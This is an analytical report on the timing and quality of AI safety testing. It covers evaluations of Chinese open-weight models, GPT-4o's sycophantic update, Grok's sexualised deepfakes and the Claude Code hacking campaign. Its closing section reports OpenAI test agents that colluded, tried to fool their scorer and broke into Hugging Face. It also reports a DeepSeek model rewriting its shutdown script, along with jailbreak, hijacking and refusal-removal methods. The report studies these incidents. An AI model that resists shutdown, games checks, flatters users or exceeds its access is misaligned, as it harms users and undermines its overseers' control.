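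The limited release gave outside testers who already had access about two more weeks to test the models, and it kept criminals from buying access during that time. Academics and security companies outside the chosen group had to wait for the launch. It is hard to say whether the delay made the launch safer, because there is no public account of what the testers and partners found.

### A framework the public cannot read

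On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework's tests are meant to measure models' hacking abilities before wider release (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026).

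The next day, White House staff went over the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Three people told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). American allies and outside researchers would have to guess how the reviews worked.

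The secrecy soon led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, and the advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). A coalition of groups from the left and right then called for the framework to be published, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), which also reported that the White House had largely left out open-source developers when it showed the framework to industry. On 10 September the framework was still unpublished, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, the Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that trusted partners still had no public criteria to meet.

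Within days of the order, the government had also reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, according to the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* says the instruction came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a weak reason to withhold the number of models reviewed or how long each review took.

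### The administration's case and its critics

The administration argues that government can protect the country from AI-enabled attacks without taking control of releases. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts the order with what it calls President Biden's "top-down" regulation. The administration reasons that private companies lead the world in AI, so officials should work with them and get the best and safest technology into use quickly. The threat is real, as shown by a case Davis Wright Tremaine cites in which Google discovered an attacker who had used an AI-developed technique to exploit an unpublished software flaw. It was the first such case Google had identified.

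Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the benefits of even the 90-day draft outweighed its drawbacks. Without an agreed process, they argued, the government would still seek access to models, but privately and on terms that changed from case to case. They also expected officials to overreact if a serious AI-enabled attack came before the government had a plan. The Fable 5 shutdown and the GPT-5.6 preview both followed within weeks of the order's signing, while the agencies were still designing the framework. Both events are evidence that improvised decisions are a problem, but they came too early to show whether the finished framework has solved it.

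There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Developers who knew the tests could train a model to score below the threshold, and the questions might reveal which attacks the government fears most. De Mooy accepts that some details should stay secret, but cites export controls as an example of how to be more open. For decades, the US government published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew which products the rules covered, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly describe the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review without publishing the test questions.

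De Mooy also wants the rules to specify when the 30 days start, whether officials can extend them and what happens when they run out. Under the proposal, the developer could release the model when the time ran out unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. Developers would get written reasons for a decision and could appeal it to another authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

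The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other weaknesses. The order provides no new funding, major developers might decline to take part, and the definition of a covered model might be too narrow. Government files containing sensitive details about models would also attract spies and criminals. Finally, the review might be too short to find the risks, which is the only one of these problems that more time would help with.

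Choosing the trusted partners gives officials another form of power. A company on the list can start repairing its systems earlier than a competitor that has to wait for the launch, and Frazier and Rozenshtein worry that officials could use this to favour some companies over others. The White House says it is "not in the business of picking winners and losers". According to De Mooy, about 100 organisations had approved access to models in August, with no published rules on who was eligible.

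The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy organisation, is most concerned about the role of the NSA, whose director both sets the threshold and decides whether a particular model has crossed it. No outside expert can catch a mistake. Tech Policy Press's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies work from published criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records.

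The Federation proposes that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as outside assessors. These centres have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity, and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation also proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

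Outside assessors would make it harder for a developer to influence the result, but they would be less independent of the government than of the developer. The centres already work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The Federation acknowledges that another assessment would take time and money but considers both manageable. But the assessors would have at most 30 days of access, so they would have to work alongside the government's own testers or start on an earlier checkpoint.

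## DeepSeek and Kimi: open-weight models tested after release

A staggered launch works only while the developer keeps the model on servers it controls. OpenAI could open GPT-5.6 to customers in stages, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. A company that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up this control. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). CAISI has published evaluations of several of these models, all after launch.

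### Why nobody can undo an open release

Developers usually publish weights on Hugging Face, where anyone can copy, run and retrain them, then publish the result. If the developer later deletes the originals, the copies keep working, and nobody has a list of who holds them. Hardware is some obstacle, because these models can need far more memory than an ordinary computer has. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 GB for that model. But a criminal group can rent a suitable server.

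Companies run a closed model's filters on their own servers, so a downloaded open-weight model comes without such filters. It keeps its trained refusals, but users can remove them, for example through further training or "abliteration", which finds the pattern of internal activity behind refusals and suppresses it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with prompts and left its refusals in place, so *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) treats the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

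An attacker who can remove an open-weight model's refusals doesn't need a jailbreak. Jailbreak tests of these models are therefore most useful to businesses that want to deploy them to customers without modification.

### DeepSeek R1: private tests in days, CAISI's in months

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, the security company KELA reported that an old jailbreak for ChatGPT also worked on R1. Four days later, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a small systematic test. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation, and applied an automated jailbreaking method. The attacks succeeded for all 50 requests against R1, compared with 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 86% against GPT-4o and 26% against o1-preview.

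Fifty requests were enough to show that R1 rarely refused. If it normally refused more than about 6% of such requests, the chance of seeing no refusals in 50 would have been less than 5%. But the sample was too small to show whether R1 was more compliant than Llama, which complied with 48 of the 50. The researchers also tested only R1's answers to questions, not what it would do as an agent with access to someone's email. Cisco sells security products, as do the companies that jailbroke GPT-5.

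CAISI published its evaluation on 30 September 2025. It covered R1, released 253 days earlier; R1-0528, an updated version released on 28 May (125 days earlier); and V3.1, released on 21 August (40 days earlier). CAISI compared the three with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, using 19 benchmarks, some of them private. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

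CAISI also tested agent hijacking. An agent that handles a user's email has to read messages from strangers, and an attacker can put instructions for the agent in one of them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on the user's login details. These results were more useful to businesses than the January results, because a hijacked agent harms a user who never asked for anything dangerous.

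The evaluation also had a political purpose. The White House had told CAISI to study Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI". He said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI also measured how often the models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with jailbreaks or hijacking.

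The security findings are credible, even though readers have reason to be wary when a government body judges its country's commercial rivals. This is partly because the weights are public, so anyone can repeat the tests, and partly because the Cisco test had pointed the same way. CAISI has since published results that favour Chinese developers. In May 2026, it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

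### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.3

CAISI's reporting lag has shortened since R1, but most of the change came in 2025.

| Model | Launch | CAISI's results | Reporting lag | What CAISI reported on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 days | Capability, cost, jailbreaks, hijacking, censorship |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days | Same |
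| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 days | Same |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days | Capability, censorship |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 30 days at most | Capability, cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days | Capability, safeguards, hijacking |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days | Hacking, with UK AISI |
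| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 days | Hacking |

The 253-day lag for R1 is a poor measure of how fast CAISI works, because the White House did not instruct it to evaluate Chinese models until the AI Action Plan of July 2025. From V3.1 onwards, the lag has been about a month, except for Kimi K3. The scope of its testing has varied more than the speed. CAISI reported no jailbreak or hijacking tests for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found only modestly better than V3.1. It also published no safeguard results for V4 Pro, which was released in April, according to Digital Today. It did find that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures had suggested about two.

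The GLM-5.2 assessment shows how much testing an evaluator can do in a month. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers. To test whether the model could be hijacked, it built a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, planted malicious instructions in them, and chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each situation. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones.

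CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and didn't say the purpose was malicious. A quick test with only the first set of requests would have made the model look much safer than it was.

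Private companies were faster again. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that by 25 June, nine days after the launch, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding software flaws. CAISI found it well behind at exploiting flaws. It scored 21% on the ExploitBench benchmark, compared with 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Both results may be right, since finding a flaw and building an attack on it are different skills. According to CAISI (2026), it finished testing on 8 July and published nine days later, so nearly a third of the lag between launch and publication came after testing ended.

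Kimi K3 is the exception because its developer launched it before publishing the weights, which were due by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that deadline. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to attack a simulated company network, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

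Testing K3 so quickly made the evaluation less thorough. The model's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and they had to estimate its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, with a wider margin of error than for other models. In Washington, CNAS has proposed an even faster schedule, with the Commerce Department publishing a national security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), a Chinese business site. Judging by K3, three days would be enough for a useful first warning about hacking, but not for hijacking tests like those on GLM-5.2.

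### Reviews before the weights were public

OpenAI's gpt-oss, released on 5 August 2025, is the clearest case of outside review before an open release. OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove the model's refusals, so it removed them itself and trained the larger of the two versions to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the "High" risk threshold in the company's safety policy.

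Repeating this training would have been expensive for outsiders, so OpenAI asked experts, including METR and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, to review its methods. The experts read a draft paper and non-public details of the training data and tests, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The reviewers could find weaknesses while OpenAI still had time to fix them, but they relied on OpenAI's account of what the model had done.

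The review mattered because gpt-oss spread so widely. CAISI's download figures for Kimi K2 Thinking imply that gpt-oss had at least twice as many Hugging Face downloads as R1 in the month after each model's release.

Z.ai instead held back the weights when it launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, warning that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reported an ExploitBench score of 54%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. It spent the next two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

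CAISI's assessment came 20 days after that, and the other outside reports took longer. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Anthropic's models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the security research firm Irregular was also concerned. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), published 76 days after the launch.

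Any work Z.ai did on the safeguards during the two weeks was not enough to stop simple attacks, and users could have removed stronger safeguards anyway. Delaying an open-weight release is more useful if the partners spend the time fixing their own software, because those fixes still work after the weights are public.

DeepSeek has adopted formal rules for open releases. Its policy of 3 December 2026, described in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), requires separate approval for publishing weights, even if the model is already available online. DeepSeek will switch off its server filters and test each model on hacking, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it will compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. A model that matches the best open one needs approval from the company's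 ethics committee. For one that matches the leading closed models, DeepSeek must also show a safety margin below critical thresholds.

These are DeepSeek's own tests, separate from the security assessment that China requires for public AI services, and the company has not promised to publish the full analysis for its most capable models. Switching off server filters is also a weaker test than OpenAI's, which included removing the refusals and retraining the model for harmful work. A model weaker than the best open one goes through the standard procedure, on the reasonable view that it gives attackers little they don't already have. But this criterion loosens whenever any company publishes a more dangerous model, as it already has for hacking with GLM-5.3.

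### Who acted on the late findings

Governments reacted to DeepSeek quickly, mostly because of concerns about privacy and data security. Italy's data protection authority moved to block DeepSeek's app on 30 January 2025, and Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on 4 February. These measures did not affect people who ran the weights on their own machines. In December 2025, an American defence law required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. CAISI's evaluation had given Congress support for that decision, but many members had wanted a ban long before.

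Cloud companies began offering R1 without waiting for external safety tests. Microsoft added it to its platform on 29 January 2025 and Amazon did so the next day, when the first jailbreak reports were only days old. Amazon advised customers to use its filters with the model. In April 2025 Microsoft published a version of R1 that it had retrained to give fewer harmful answers and to discuss subjects that the original avoided. Microsoft could do this only because R1's weights were open, and the changes helped only people who switched to the new version.

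Most users seem to have kept using DeepSeek's models after the jailbreaks became public in the first week. Downloads rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. Much of this use was hard to track, and a company that does not know its supplier's software contains R1 cannot act on even an early warning about it.

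Developers can make more use of late findings because they can change the next model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking and jailbreaks better than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. Z.ai had therefore made progress on the weaknesses CAISI reported in DeepSeek's models, though that report may not have been the reason. DeepSeek's own record is less encouraging, since FAR.AI found in May 2026 that an old public jailbreak still worked on its newer model. DeepSeek's December policy came about a week after the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, and 12% with them. The timing suggests the report prompted the policy, but DeepSeek may have been preparing it for months.

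Defenders can also use findings about closed models as advance notice. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on narrow hacking tasks and one from the previous November on other hacking tests. A bank that reads about a dangerous ability in a new closed model therefore has perhaps four to seven months to fix its systems before criminals can download a model with the same ability and no working safeguards.

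## GPT-4o and Grok: harms that users found first

Security companies jailbroke GPT-5 within a day of its launch, but they were looking for weaknesses to report. It is worse when ordinary users run into a flaw first, or learn that they can use it against other people. This happened with an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, and later with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

Harm soon after a launch can have causes other than late external testing. Four questions help to determine whether late testing contributed: was the flaw present at launch, who found it, how long was the exposure period, and could a test of one to four weeks have caught it? A test prevents harm only if the developer acts on the result, so a longer testing window would probably have made little difference if the developer already knew about the risk and launched anyway.

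### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI started rolling out its GPT-4o update on 24 April 2025, almost a year after the model's launch, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

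By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users were therefore exposed for about five days from the start of the rollout, with a partial fix after three. The period was short, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

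The flaw came from how OpenAI trained the update. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

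OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions, seemed to like it. But an A/B test relies partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that had helped cause the problem, so a model that flatters people is likely to do well on it. A longer test might only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

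Some of OpenAI's expert testers, experienced staff who talk to each new model before release, said that GPT-4o's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to this vague warning, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

An update also got less scrutiny than a new model. OpenAI reserved outside red-teaming for frontier models and risky new products, and published system cards only for big launches. It did not announce this update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who has no bad intentions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its release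 process included no test for sycophancy.

A one-week test could almost certainly have caught the flaw. A tester could describe a hundred bad plans to the old and new versions, sound enthusiastic about each one, and count how often each version approved. OpenAI did not run such a test, and four more weeks of the tests it did run would not have made up for that. The company also ignored some warnings, since it knew of the general risk and its testers had doubts, but nobody had told it that this version was dangerous. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems of this kind block a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

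The model's replies are better documented than their effects on users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with aphorisms in praise of hunger. This shows that the model would encourage a dangerous illness, but the user was not ill. A New York Times article about people sent "spiraling" by a chatbot's answers prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. It is hard to attribute such harm to the April update, because the update was live for only five days and OpenAI had worried about sycophancy in earlier versions too.

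### Grok 4 without a safety report

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and subscribers could start using it right after a livestreamed presentation, according to VentureBeat. The company published no system card with it, although it had signed the Seoul commitments, which included transparency, a year earlier. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing. Hendrycks said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless".

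People outside xAI soon noticed that when users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, and some searches turned up a viral meme in which an earlier version of Grok called itself "MechaHitler". That version had praised Hitler the same week. xAI said it had spotted the problems and changed the model's prompts. It had done so by 17 July, so if the changes worked, the exposure period was at most eight days.

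Both flaws were present at launch. A tester who asked the model a few questions about itself with web search on could have found the underlying behavior within a week. The "MechaHitler" answer would have been harder to predict, because the meme was only days old at launch. A tester in June would have seen the model look up its own name but might have got a harmless result. A model that searches the web can therefore develop new faults after testing ends, even if nobody changes it.

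The missing report did not cause these faults, and there is no sign they injured anyone. But without it, outsiders could not tell whether xAI had looked for such behaviour before the launch. xAI published a model card in August, about six weeks after the launch. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, covers malicious use, loss of control, hacking, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

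### Sexualised images of real people

Grok has a public account on X, xAI's social network. In late December 2025, users began sending it photos of real women and children and asking it to remove their clothes, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. Grok posted the results publicly. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

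Outsiders started counting almost immediately. Indicator reported an early estimate by Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, and TechSpot reported a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh. The Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, published larger estimates on 22 January.

| Who made the estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
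| Copyleaks | 31 December | Reviewed a stream of Grok's images | About one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, which it called conservative |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysed Grok's images | 85% sexualised |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | Used two AI models to sort 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and applied the share to all 4.4 million | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, sexualised images of women |
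| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Classified a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of a statistical model, and scaled up to 4.6 million | 65%, or about 3 million, sexualised images of men, women or children |

The two largest estimates differ partly because the Times counted only images of women. CCDH also defined "sexualised" broadly enough to include anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would presumably count. CCDH did not estimate how many of the people had consented, as AFP pointed out in a report carried by SpaceDaily, so the 3 million figure is not a count of victims.

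CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes about age. Some later accounts treat the estimate as a minimum. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which also assumes that every image meets the legal definition. Even so, there is no serious doubt that Grok published a very large number of sexualised images of real people, some of them children. By 5 January, women whose photos users had altered were publicly demanding that the altered images be removed.

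### Restrictions in January and complaints in June

X first limited image creation to paying users, on 8 January according to The Times or 9 January according to The Independent. The limit greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still use Grok to undress people in images, according to Futurism. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user in any country. X would also block users from generating images of real people in bikinis where such images are illegal, as *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains.

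The exposure period differed by product. For Grok's account on X, it was about 16 days, counting from 29 December, when CCDH's sample begins. That may be slightly too short, because Conger and colleagues found that the account still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits a week later. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child abuse, had already linked the app to sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

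The problem had not clearly ended by June. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* that on 11 June Canada's privacy commissioner found that the deepfakes had broken the country's privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough. On 12 June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit images still on the platform. If the commissioner was right, the exposure period for Grok as a whole was at least 164 days.

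The number of days also doesn't show how much harm can happen in each one. The Times estimated that Grok published an average of 200,000 sexualised images of women a day before the first restriction. Removing the images later could not undo the harm, because other users had already seen them and could have saved copies.

### What regulators did

By early January, authorities in countries including France, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, and some countries banned Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, moved fast at first. It contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act a week later (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

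The case then slowed down. On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, so it could pursue the network that had spread the images but not the company that had built the model. Later that month, according to Digital Policy Alert, it announced that its researchers would test X and Grok in February and March, using accounts that Ofcom controlled. This external test came about seven weeks after the abuse began. In October, nine months into the case, Ofcom narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it had not yet made a finding on whether X broke the law.

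The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. The Commission is examining whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before adding them to the network, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The EU later banned AI systems intended to make sexual images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, companies have needed adequate safeguards against such images before they put an AI system on the EU market (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

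In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, on 23 November 2026 for breaking consumer protection law (Chen, 2026, *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*). Both states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was illegal in itself (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). No court has ruled on these claims, or on a separate accusation that xAI trained Grok on images of child sexual abuse.

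X and xAI have blamed users. An X spokesperson said in January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July xAI sued a man for using Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). The user may well be liable, but that doesn't settle whether xAI should have released a tool that carried out the request.

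### A known risk

A tester with a photo of a clothed adult volunteer could have found this flaw in minutes rather than four weeks. Testing for sexualized images of children is harder because making them is a crime in many countries, even for a tester, but the results for adults would have been enough of a warning. A short test could not have predicted the volume, which grew fourteenfold after Musk's posts. The tester would also have needed the finished product, because Grok published its images on a large social network, which made the harm much greater.

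The evidence suggests that the company ignored a foreseeable risk. xAI had introduced a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content in August 2025, so it knew that people wanted such images from Grok. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, citing The Washington Post, writes that Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025. X introduced a much stricter block within six days of its first restriction, so some protection was technically feasible before the abuse began.

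Vergnolle concludes that Grok lacked guardrails by choice, because the company prioritized speed, an edgy image and its market value. That is an opinion about motives, and the European investigation that might test it was still open in December 2026. Carelessness would also explain much of the evidence. Either way, an extra month of outside testing would have helped only if the testers could have stopped the release, or if publishing their results had embarrassed the company into fixing the problem.

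The GPT-4o update revised an existing model, and the image abuse began with a feature on a social network rather than the launch of a new frontier model. A rule that covered only new models could have missed both.

### A hacking campaign that Anthropic detected

Some misuse would be hard to prevent even with careful testing before launch. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese government sponsored the hackers. It had detected suspicious activity through its monitoring in mid-September, and over the next ten days it closed the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities.

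The hackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless out of context. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have found passwords that did not work.

Part of this weakness was probably present at launch, since the model had the necessary skills and users could get its help by lying about who they were. Testers can measure those skills and how well such lies work in a few weeks. But they cannot easily turn the results into a safeguard, because legitimate security companies send many of the same requests. The attack could be recognised only from a pattern across many requests from real accounts, which do not exist before launch. Testing could still have helped indirectly, for instance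 by leading the developer to monitor more closely for hacking or to start with a limited release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview the following April.

The exposure period is uncertain because closing the accounts ended this campaign, but another group could try the same trick with new accounts. Most of the details also come from Anthropic, which benefits if people believe its monitoring works. Such reports don't include the attacks that monitoring misses, and no developer can monitor hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

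## The Hugging Face break-in: harm before a launch

The hackers who used Claude Code were outsiders misusing a commercially available model. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke into another company during a test, with no hacker directing them. OpenAI never intended to launch the model that did most of the damage.

### How a hacking test spread to another company

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent (a model working by itself with software tools) must write a working attack on a known software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’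 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents later discussed. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and found they could leave messages for each other on the package server. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face.

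Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the answers to their tasks. They didn't submit these answers, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never included such a check, but agents searched for ways to fool it and attacked Hugging Face partly to find out how the scoring worked. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside the task, but few held back.

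| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first known message for other agents |
| 26 May | Agents get unauthorised internet access; around this time, an OpenAI team notices such activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the hacking test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the package server, and shuts it down |
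| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and set up a new message board |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to stop the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its models to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
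| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research begin work at OpenAI |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their reports |

The agents found leaked login details online and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace login details, but found no tampering with its public models and datasets. On 19 July agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, although OpenAI says no customer data was affected.

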